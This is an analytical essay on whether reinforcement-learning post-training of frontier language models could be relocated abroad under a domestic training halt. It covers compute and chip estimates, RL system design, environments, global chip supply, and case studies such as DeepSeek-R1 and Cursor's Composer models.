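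The evidence for this year is more indirect. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher who heads Trillium Labs, told an audience at Cornell in November that complete post-training at the frontier was "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements". In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the situation to pretraining at the start of 2023, when it was moving out of reach for most academic groups. Lambert doesn't give RL's share of the computation, and what is unaffordable for a university can be a minor expense for a frontier company. Still, it would be odd for someone in Lambert's position to say this if post-training had stayed at 5% of a typical pretraining budget.

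The Anthropic disclosure also shows how far off such estimates can be. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about model sizes, had supposed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 50,000 H100s' worth of computation. After the disclosure, he halved that to 25,000 in a reply to backslashN. Pretraining is relatively easy to estimate, because the basic formula is simple and the rough amounts of data are familiar. Estimates of RL deserve at least as much doubt, because they depend on the number and length of rollouts, which companies hardly ever publish.

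### From operations to chips

Two training runs with the same FLOP count can need very different numbers of chips, because they can differ in how much of each chip's arithmetic capacity they use. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can load a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In a rollout, the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to load the active weights again for each one. It can share each load among many rollouts, but long rollouts fill its memory and limit how many it can handle at once, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

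Chips also wait for each other and for the environment. If one rollout in a batch runs to 300,000 tokens and the others stop at 50,000, most of the hardware may be idle until the long one finishes. When an agent starts a ten-minute software test, its chip has less to do until the test ends. Kourabi and Patel call long rollouts "terrible for GPU utilization". Many laboratories now update the weights while slow rollouts are still running. This can double the number of updates in a given time, but some rollouts then continue on partly outdated calculations.

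*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis of two Chinese developers, assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, though its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%. These ranges are plausible values for converting FLOP into dollars, not measurements. Denain and Wu chose the pretraining range for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

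The conversion itself is short:

Chip-days = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

Dividing the chip-days for RL by those for pretraining, on the same type of chip, gives:

Chip-day ratio = RL share × (pretraining utilisation ÷ RL utilisation)

As an illustration, suppose that a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation this takes about 16.7 million chip-days, or 279,000 chips for 60 days. RL at 10% utilisation would then take:

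| RL share | RL computation | Chip-days | Chips for 60 days | Chip-day ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.9 million | 49,000 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.9 million | 98,000 | 0.35 |
| about 29% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16.7 million | 279,000 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 58.5 million | 975,000 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the RL run takes one-twentieth as much arithmetic as pretraining but needs more than one-sixth as many chips. At the rents that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $105 million to $210 million, against $600 million to $1.2 billion for pretraining. At an RL share of about 29%, RL needs as many chips as pretraining. In the last row, moving only the RL would be much harder than moving only the pretraining.

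The break-even point is very sensitive to the two utilisation figures. It rises to 133% with Epoch's lowest value for pretraining and its highest for RL. With the opposite extremes it falls to 14%, and if RL utilisation is only 1%, the bottom of the appendix's range, it falls to about 3%. At 3%, premise 2 would already have been false for several 2025 models. Such low utilisation seems unlikely in a large run, because a company paying hundreds of millions of dollars for chips has a strong incentive to raise it. But long agentic rollouts both lower utilisation and raise the RL share, so the two effects tend to occur together.

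The conversion also applies to figures that developers have given in chip time. At the utilisation in the example, DeepSeek's "more than 10%" for V3.2 would be an RL share of only about 3% in FLOP. If xAI meant that Grok 4's RL took as much chip time as its pretraining, RL may have used nearer 29% than 100% of pretraining's FLOP. If xAI meant that the two used equal FLOP, RL would have taken several times as much chip time as pretraining. Chip time is the better unit for judging whether a developer could move the work.

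Counting every chip as an H100 overstates the difficulty in some ways. Newer chips are several times faster, so both of the example's runs would need fewer of them, although the ratio between the runs would stay about the same. Chips with plenty of memory for their price also suit rollouts well, even if their peak speed is modest. Kourabi and Patel give this as a reason why Amazon's Trainium chips make economic sense for Anthropic's RL. Low utilisation on an H100 partly reflects that the chip has more arithmetic speed than the job can use.

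A developer with half the chips can also do the same post-training in about twice the time. Doubling the chips doesn't necessarily halve the time, because each update to the weights has to follow the previous one. Cheng and colleagues found that running more rollouts in parallel could not make up for too few sequential updates.

### Which runs are still small

In late 2026, "far less computation" is still accurate for most kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and safety training take little computation compared with pretraining a large model. So does RL on problems with short, checkable answers, at least at the scale that was usual in 2025. With an RL share of 5–10% and the utilisation in the example, a developer would need between a sixth and a third as many chips as for pretraining, which is a real saving but a smaller one than the FLOP figures suggest.

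The phrase was wrong for Composer 2.5 and is doubtful for the largest agentic runs, which matter most to a frontier company. There is no published figure from this year for post-training's share of computation in the biggest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The evidence is consistent with anything from 10% to 100%, and the break-even point in chips lies within that range.

More efficient pretraining could change the comparison even if RL stayed as it is. The coding-model company Magic has reported a pretraining method more than ten times as efficient as that of the leading open-weight models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of its models predicts unseen private code about as well as the base model of DeepSeek's largest V4, using roughly a fiftieth of the FLOP. If a developer cut its pretraining computation by a factor of ten and left its RL alone, RL that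 had taken 5% as much computation as pretraining would take 50% as much. Premise 2 would then be false in chip-days, but this would hardly reassure an official enforcing a halt, since pretraining would also be easier to move.

For that reason, the absolute size of a run matters more than its RL share. At 10% utilisation, RL for a Claude model just under Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP needed about 9,300 H100s for 60 days if the RL share was 5%, and about 98,000 if it was 100%. The larger figure is about a tenth of the million H100 equivalents that Cursor attributes to a single American site, Colossus 2. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January, and Nesov guesses that this pretraining will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At an RL share of 5%, RL for that model would need about 146,000 H100s for 60 days, about 50% more than the smaller model would need at 100%.

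Developers choose how much RL to do, so none of these figures is a minimum. An RL run improves a model that already works and can stop at almost any point, whereas a pretraining run that stops a tenth of the way through leaves a poor model. Cursor has used RL on its customers' coding sessions to release an improved version of its Composer model several times a day. A developer with too few chips abroad could therefore do a smaller run and accept a smaller gain.

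OpenAI's chart for o1 gives some idea of how much a model improves with more RL computation. Epoch AI recounts an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who read from the chart that 100 times more RL computation raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to about 66%, with roughly equal gains for each tenfold increase. On that curve, a developer with only a tenth of the computation would score 16 or 17 points lower. Epoch AI warns that this slope is read off a few points on an unlabelled axis, and that RL methods have probably improved a good deal since. If each tenfold increase now brings a larger gain, a developer short of chips loses more by doing a smaller run, but the RL it can still do also achieves more.

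## What post-training needs besides raw computation

A developer with 100,000 spare H100s in another country would need more than chips to start post-training there. Premise 3 is that it can get everything else it needs abroad. Some of these things are files that are easy to copy, and others take months to build. The design of an RL system determines which of its parts have to be close together.

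### How an RL system works

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, divide the system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. One training step goes like this:

1. The generator, a group of chips holding a copy of the current model, takes a batch of tasks and writes several rollouts for each.
2. The environment carries out whatever the model asks for along the way, such as a web search or a software test, and sends back the result. It scores the rollout at the end.
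3. The trainer, a separate group of chips, compares each score with the average for the same task and changes the weights to make the better rollouts more likely.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator.

Prime Intellect, a company that builds open-source training systems, published the details of such a run in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). The run used 60 machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each (an H200 is roughly an H100 with more memory). The generator ran on 44 machines and the trainer on 16. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, for a total of 4,096 rollouts. Each step took about 25 minutes.

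In practice the stages overlap. The generator doesn't usually wait for new weights, so the trainer often learns from attempts by an earlier version of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that it learned just as well from attempts up to four steps out of date. Because RL works despite this delay, the generator and trainer can be far apart.

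### Which connections have to be fast

The generator and the environment exchange text and sometimes screenshots, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes training a model to operate desktop computers. The practice desktops ran on rented cloud machines, and a relay service connected them to the AI chips. Only the weight updates and the trainer's internal traffic had to stay inside the chip cluster.

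Finished rollouts are small too. Assuming ten bytes per token, the batch from an INTELLECT-3 step would have been about 2.7 gigabytes even if all 4,096 rollouts had reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. A connection of 15 megabits a second could deliver that in the 25 minutes available. Some developers send more data for each token. Cursor, for example, also sends a record of which parts of the model handled the token, so that the trainer can repeat the calculation exactly.

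Sending the weights back is harder. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues sent 62 gigabytes to machines around the world after every step. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home fibre connection. Sending a trillion weights at two bytes each would take more than seven hours at that speed.

Developers have largely solved this by sending only what changed. An RL step alters most weights by so little that they round to the same stored number. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites a measurement in which the average change was 20.3 gibibytes, or 1.98% of the full model. Sending that much would take about five minutes at INTELLECT-2's speed. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor reduced its changes to a few gigabytes a step for a model with 1.04 trillion weights. It sent them through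 ordinary cloud storage to generators in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the trainer. The job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four.

The loss of speed can be small. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) reports that RL spread over as many as four regions came within 8.91% of the output of a single data centre with an ideal network, although the largest model had only 14 billion weights. Some developers still prefer fast links for transferring weights. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sending weights directly from chip to chip, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) mentions a Moonshot system that updates a trillion-weight model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds. Cursor's experience suggests that fast links are convenient but not necessary.

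The trainer's own chips do need a fast network. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, and they exchange partial results many times during each training step. Senghaas and colleagues connected their machines at 400 gigabits a second, nearly 700 times the speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts. They tested the network before every run because one faulty link can hold up all the others.

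Pretraining requires more frequent communication between chips than RL because every chip helps compute the weight updates. In Olmo 3's pretraining, 1,024 chips processed about two million tokens a second, so a typical batch of several million tokens took a few seconds. After each batch, the chips had to combine their corrections to all 32 billion weights before continuing. In RL, most of the chips can work for many minutes between exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues also argue that late corrections do more damage than late rollouts, since a rollout from a slightly old model can still be a good example to learn from.

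Companies can nevertheless spread pretraining over several sites. *Multicluster training* notes that OpenAI used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and quotes a description of a Microsoft network with up to 400 terabits of bandwidth for training across regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem* concludes that dozens of sites could share a very large pretraining run if a fibre network of about 4,800 kilometres connected them. A developer moving pretraining abroad would therefore need either one enormous site or a dedicated network between several. For RL, it would need one well-connected cluster for the trainer and could put the generators wherever it had chips. At INTELLECT-3's ratio of trainer to generator machines, about 26,000 chips in a run of 98,000 would have to be in that cluster.

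This flexibility makes the weights harder to secure, because every generator site needs a full copy. Prime Intellect could send INTELLECT-2 to volunteers because it was going to publish the model anyway, but a frontier company would be placing a copy of its most valuable secret at each additional site.

### What two public runs achieved

INTELLECT-2 shows that RL can work over the internet, though the model it trained improved little. Over two weeks, volunteers' machines generated rollouts and a central cluster trained on them, with rollouts using about 4.5 times as much computation as training. The model, which has 32 billion weights, started from QwQ-32B, which had already had a lot of RL. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test. It barely changed on the 2025 AIME, and fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following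 instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the starting model and suggest that a better base model or better tasks would help.

INTELLECT-3 ran in one cluster and gained more. Senghaas and colleagues started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese company Z.ai, which has 106 billion weights with 12 billion active at a time. They did supervised fine-tuning, RL and a number of experiments on 512 H200s over two months, so the whole project took at most about 31,000 chip-days, less than Olmo 3's pretraining. This table compares the result with Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base:

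| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 |

The INTELLECT-3 report names a team of 22 people. So a small company can gather everything post-training needs and get better results than the base model's original developer, at least on these tests. But much of INTELLECT-3's fine-tuning data consisted of worked solutions by DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model than the one in training. A company already at the frontier has no better public model to learn from and has to produce its own examples.

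### What has to be abroad and what can stay behind

The base model is the easiest item to move physically. The model behind Composer 2 takes up about two terabytes at two bytes a weight, so it fits on a single disk. The law may still prohibit the developer from sending it abroad.

Environments are harder to obtain than pretraining data, which could come from the whole web, because most don't exist until somebody builds them. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that build environments for sale. A copy of a shopping or delivery website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For specialist work, developers hire doctors, lawyers or accountants, usually for at least three months, to write the tasks and scoring rules. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over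 $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Automation helps most with coding. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that searched about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software for ones that could become tasks. To qualify, a change had to fix a described problem and come with tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. Only 21,336 qualified, under 5%. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train V3.2. Demand for RL data keeps growing. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several laboratories, as saying that RL had grown from under a quarter of the company's training work to over half in about six months.

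Environments are therefore a bottleneck for new progress, but much less of one for moving post-training abroad, because they are software. Kourabi and Patel say that developers buy the website copies once and reuse them for later models, so a company that already owned thousands could copy them along with the weights. Environments that depend on other systems the company runs would be harder to move. Cursor, for instance, runs a duplicate of its product's servers during training, because its model trains with the same tools that customers use. If a grader is itself a large model, the developer also needs chips to run it.

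Environments also become less useful as a model improves, because it learns nothing from tasks that it always solves. In one of the test runs by Chen and colleagues, 55% of the problems were solved in every rollout, and the average score stayed flat. A developer could leave with an excellent stock of tasks and find, after a few months of training, that its model could already solve most of them reliably. It would then need the vendors and specialists again, or a good automatic way to make harder tasks.

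The practice computers, or sandboxes, run on ordinary processors, which are far easier to rent than AI chips. Senghaas and colleagues ran over 4,000 sandboxes at once and aimed to fit 256 on each machine, which would take about 16 machines. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes per cluster, each able to run a browser, and can start more than 500 a second. Running the sandboxes is harder than renting the machines. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 simultaneous rollouts with a commercial sandbox service, some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start. The cause was an account limit, which the company later raised, but by then they had cut back to 96 rollouts and lost efficiency.

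Training software is partly public. Prime Intellect has released everything it used for INTELLECT-3, and *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes another open system, which its developers ran on 64 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That system also supports hardware from several manufacturers. A frontier company would bring its own software, which might not suit the chips available abroad. Cursor, for example, wrote its low-level training code only for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anthropic has more options because it uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, but a run tuned for one would still need work to run well on another.

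Post-training needs experienced people because small technical choices can ruin a run days after it starts. Cursor found that using a slightly less exact method of division in one part of its calculations made training fail after roughly a hundred steps. Jaghouar and colleagues had to turn off a standard tool for speeding up code because models trained with it eventually collapsed. With INTELLECT-3, tiny differences between the generator's arithmetic and the trainer's could crash a run after several days. These teams have published their fixes, so some of this knowledge is available to anyone. Still, Chen and colleagues had many failed runs, even though they study such systems for a living and had help from the software's developers. A company with a dozen or two experienced engineers, on site or remote, could probably manage a run like INTELLECT-3. A run on 100,000 chips would take more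 people, but nobody has published how many.

The pretraining corpus is the main thing the developer can leave behind, along with the systems for collecting and cleaning it. The fine-tuning data for INTELLECT-3 came to about 220 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4. However, the developer would need part of the corpus abroad if it wanted to do midtraining there, which means training the base model further before RL. Cursor did this with Composer 2's base model, using a large collection of mostly code, after finding with a smaller model that better results in this phase led to better results in RL. The developer can also leave behind the chips that serve its customers, if the halt lets it go on serving them.

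### One run is not a research programme

The requirements described so far are for a single run whose method already works. Developers find that method by trying many others first, and these experiments use most of their computation. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pretraining, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

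If those shares applied to post-training alone, the whole post-training programme would take far more chip-days than the run it supports. In the earlier example, RL with a tenth of pretraining's computation took 5.9 million chip-days. Dividing that by 22.6% and by 9.6% gives 26 to 61 million chip-days for the programme, compared with 16.7 million for the pretraining run. A developer that could move one RL run abroad fairly easily might be unable to move the work needed to produce the next one.

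The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of many runs. A single video model also accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training figure, and without it MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. The estimates measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of FLOP is probably lower than their share of spending. Spending is the better measure for relocation, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has published separate figures for post-training, where experiments may cost more or less than in pretraining.

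A developer ordered to stop may not need to repeat its experiments, because it would already have a finished recipe, meaning the tasks, settings and order of training that worked last time. Denain and Wu make a related point that competitors can copy a result for a fraction of its original cost once they know what works. More of the same training would probably have improved INTELLECT-3, for example, because its test scores were still rising when Senghaas and colleagues stopped.

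No one has directly measured how long such a recipe would stay useful, but there are reasons to think it would be months. Cursor released three versions of Composer between February and May 2026, changing the base model, the tasks or the amount of training each time. A recipe can also fail if a developer runs it for longer. In their trials before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saw an early warning sign after about 150 steps, and every trial then collapsed. They found QwQ-32B harder to train stably than another model built on the same pretrained base, and suspect that its earlier RL caused this. If they are right, each further round of RL on the same weights will need more experiments to keep it stable.

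A recipe that its owner would soon have replaced can still have value, depending on what rivals are doing. If the halt stopped every leading developer, a company with last year's recipe and working chips might stay ahead for a long time. But if foreign rivals carried on with full research programmes, that recipe could be out of date within two or three of their releases.

The strength of this objection also depends on what the halt covers. A limit on large runs alone would leave small experiments legal at home. The test runs by Chen and colleagues used between 56 and 256 chips each. Under such a limit, a developer could keep its research staff and most of its experiments where they were, so the objection would be much weaker than under a halt on all RL, where it would still apply in full.

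### Chips outside the leading companies

The leading developers leave plenty of AI hardware unused by them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together with the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, they probably had less than half of the total, which leaves at least 8 million. The largest RL run estimated earlier, 146,000 H100s for 60 days, would need less than 2% of those.

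These estimates are tentative. If new chips take six months to go into service instead of three, the total at the end of 2025 was nearer 12 million. Epoch AI also counted chips by company, not by country, so the 8 million includes a lot of hardware in the United States. An American halt would presumably cover RL there, whoever owned the chips.

Most of the remainder already has users. Google and Meta need large numbers of chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see, and cloud companies have committed much of their capacity in long-term contracts. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. It also reports, in the overview of AI chips in *Our latest work* (updated on 18 November), that demand still exceeds supply. A developer that suddenly needs 100,000 chips in one country therefore has to outbid their current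 users or wait for a new data centre. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered hardware into service in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year, but a customer first has to get the chips and the building.

Anthropic has shown that a very large deal is possible. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computation in 2025. xAI was a direct competitor with spare capacity, the site was in Tennessee, and no government was trying to stop the work. A developer under a halt would instead need to find a seller abroad quickly, and the seller would know about the urgency.

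Volunteers are unlikely to supply the missing computation. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralised training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically reach frontier scale, but that its organisers are unlikely to gather enough computation to do so this decade.

A developer's existing contracts for chips abroad matter more than the world's total supply. A company that already serves customers from data centres in Europe or Asia could switch some of its chips there to generating rollouts, which is nearly the same work. It would lose the revenue from those chips, and would still need a cluster with a fast internal network for the trainer. A company with no chips abroad would have to find them in a market where its rivals are already short of chips.

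## What post-training has added to models whose pretraining was finished

Premise 4 is that post-training adds substantial capability without new pretraining. The most direct test is to compare one base model's scores before and after post-training. Few published cases allow a clean comparison, because leading companies rarely disclose which base model a product uses.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) was the first detailed case. It describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek built on the V3 base model, which has 671 billion weights (37 billion active at a time) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL, with no fine-tuning on worked examples, so its gains came from RL alone.

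The tasks were problems in mathematics, coding and logic that a program could mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The program gave each answer a mark for being correct and another for keeping its reasoning in a separate section. The training software then adjusted the marks by a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

Adjusted score = (score − average of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

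The standard deviation measures how widely the 16 scores are spread. Ignoring the marks for format, suppose four answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve are wrong and score 0. Each right answer gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, it gets nearly +4. Training makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely, so a rare success on a hard problem has a strong effect. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

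R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each and generated about 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million in total. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Its answers also became much longer, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as it learned to check its own work.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement. AIME 2024 took place before V3's training data ended in July 2024, so the base model might have seen the problems online, although DeepSeek filtered out text that matched them. But the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad came after that date, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary version of V3.

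R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, did RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 more examples and finished with more RL. The extra stages mostly made the model more usable. R1 scored 83.3% for following instructions, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%, but its AIME score of 79.8% was hardly better than R1-Zero's.

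*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports the training costs in a supplement. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, and producing its fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. Together, these make up the 147,000 chip-hours given earlier. They would cost about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), compared with $5.3 million for pretraining V3. R1-Zero's run alone cost about 3.8% as much as pretraining. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and test runs, and the R1 figure presumably does too.

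The jump from 15.6% overstates what DeepSeek gained in practice, because a raw base model often fails to give a usable answer. The ordinary V3, which had already had some post-training, scored 39.2%. V3 is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek had trained it partly on the outputs of an earlier R1-style model. Compared with either model, RL roughly doubled the score or more, for about a twentieth of the cost of pretraining.

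### OpenAI's models after GPT-4o

OpenAI may have run a much larger test of premise 4. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel claimed that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the base model of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. They attribute 18 months of improvement to "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone".

The scores rose a great deal. This table uses DeepSeek's published comparison to show the changes from GPT-4o to o1 and from V3 to R1. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source software projects, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

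| Test | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 9.3 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 23.6 | 96.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 32.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 49.9 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 38.8 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 38.2 | 47.0 |

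Both companies' models improved most in competition mathematics and programming, and much less in software engineering and factual recall. Software engineering scores rose later. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 30.8% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-4o, 69.1% for o3 and 74.9% for GPT-5. DeepSeek's figure for GPT-4o was 38.8%. The model version and the testing software can shift a score by several points.

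OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that these models share a base, and outsiders disagree about it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1 but considers it very possible that o3 was based on GPT-4.1. In the LessWrong discussion *What is o3's base model?*, one commenter points out that o3-mini has the same knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends) as GPT-4o and o1, late 2023. Another replies that evidence about o3-mini may not apply to o3. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* considers how OpenAI might build a later model, including by post-training GPT-4.5 or distilling it into a smaller base model. The distilled model would benefit from newer pretraining even if it were no larger than GPT-4o.

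Kourabi and Patel also give a reason to doubt that RL alone produced the improvement. They explain that when an OpenAI model has a later cutoff date, the company has continued midtraining the same model. Meta used a trillion tokens to midtrain one recent model, and Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI used five to ten times more. If they are right, OpenAI's midtraining used a third to two thirds as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pretrain all of V3 (14.8 trillion). Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of that text from the effect of RL. A developer that moved only RL abroad would get only part of the improvement.

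Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 doesn't require knowing whether they share a base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, yet beat it on useful work such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. To illustrate, it supposes that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training could match the performance of $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training.

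Kourabi and Patel credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period, so OpenAI's choice of post-training doesn't show that pretraining had stopped improving models. OpenAI was also short of chips. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months. OpenAI had good reason to choose post-training while chips were scarce and the new methods were still producing gains with little compute. A developer under a halt would also be short of chips, but those early gains would already have been made.

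### Cursor's models on a known base

The best-documented case from 2026 is Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5, because the base model is public. After Composer 2 came out in March, Moonshot confirmed in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5 and added continued pretraining and RL. Composer 2.5 followed 60 days later on the same base. The next table shows its scores, its improvements over Composer 2 (Digital Applied, 2026) and rivals' scores (Handy AI's *Model Drop*). CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks.

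| Test | Composer 2.5 | Points gained over Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 63.2 | 11 | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8 | 6 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3 | 7 | 69.4 | 82.7 |

Cursor had brought an open model within two points of Opus 4.7, then one of Anthropic's leading models, on all three tests. GPT-5.5 was still well ahead on Terminal-Bench. All three are coding tests, so they don't measure whether Composer 2.5 improved at anything else. The improvement also took a lot of computation, since Cursor's share was 85% of the model's total. Composer 2.5 supports premise 4 but counts against premise 2.

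Continued pretraining on code also makes it harder to isolate the effect of post-training in this case, and Cursor has not disclosed the data it used, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 1.5, which added only RL, would be a better test if its base model were publicly known.

A small experiment in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much the extra pretraining might matter. It compared models with and without a midtraining phase in which they practised filling in missing parts of programs, and kept the post-training the same. The midtraining added 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 7 billion weights and 3.0 for one with 14 billion. With a different post-training method, the smaller model gained 5.3 points. Gains of that size could account for a good part of the 6 to 11 point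 difference between Composer 2 and 2.5, although Cursor's model is far larger and its tests were different.

This uncertainty matters less for judging the relocation argument than for isolating the effect of RL, because a developer abroad could also do some continued pretraining if it had the data and a cluster with a fast internal network. Cursor's results show what continued pretraining and RL can achieve together, but they are weaker evidence for a plan that moves only RL.

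### Measuring the gain as pretraining saved

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Researchers deal with this by converting both into compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which pretraining computation would have had to grow to produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

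1. Measure the score of a model trained with computation C.
2. Measure its score after the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments of their own and often could not estimate C′ directly, so they looked for published cases in which an improved small model beat a larger one. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that Meta fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the CEG on those tests was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as Toolformer's original training.

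"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed post-training techniques and estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of each, which is how many times more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. Most had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. The paper expresses little confidence in any single estimate but describes the whole set as a fair indication of the typical benefit.

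InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human examples and preferences, had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions but no gain on many other language tests, so its training was not equivalent to 3,900 times more pretraining in general. Davidson and colleagues also counted techniques that involve no training, such as asking a model to think step by step, which had a CEG above 9 on many tests. A halt on training would leave those techniques legal at home. The gains from several techniques can't safely be multiplied together, since they may overlap.

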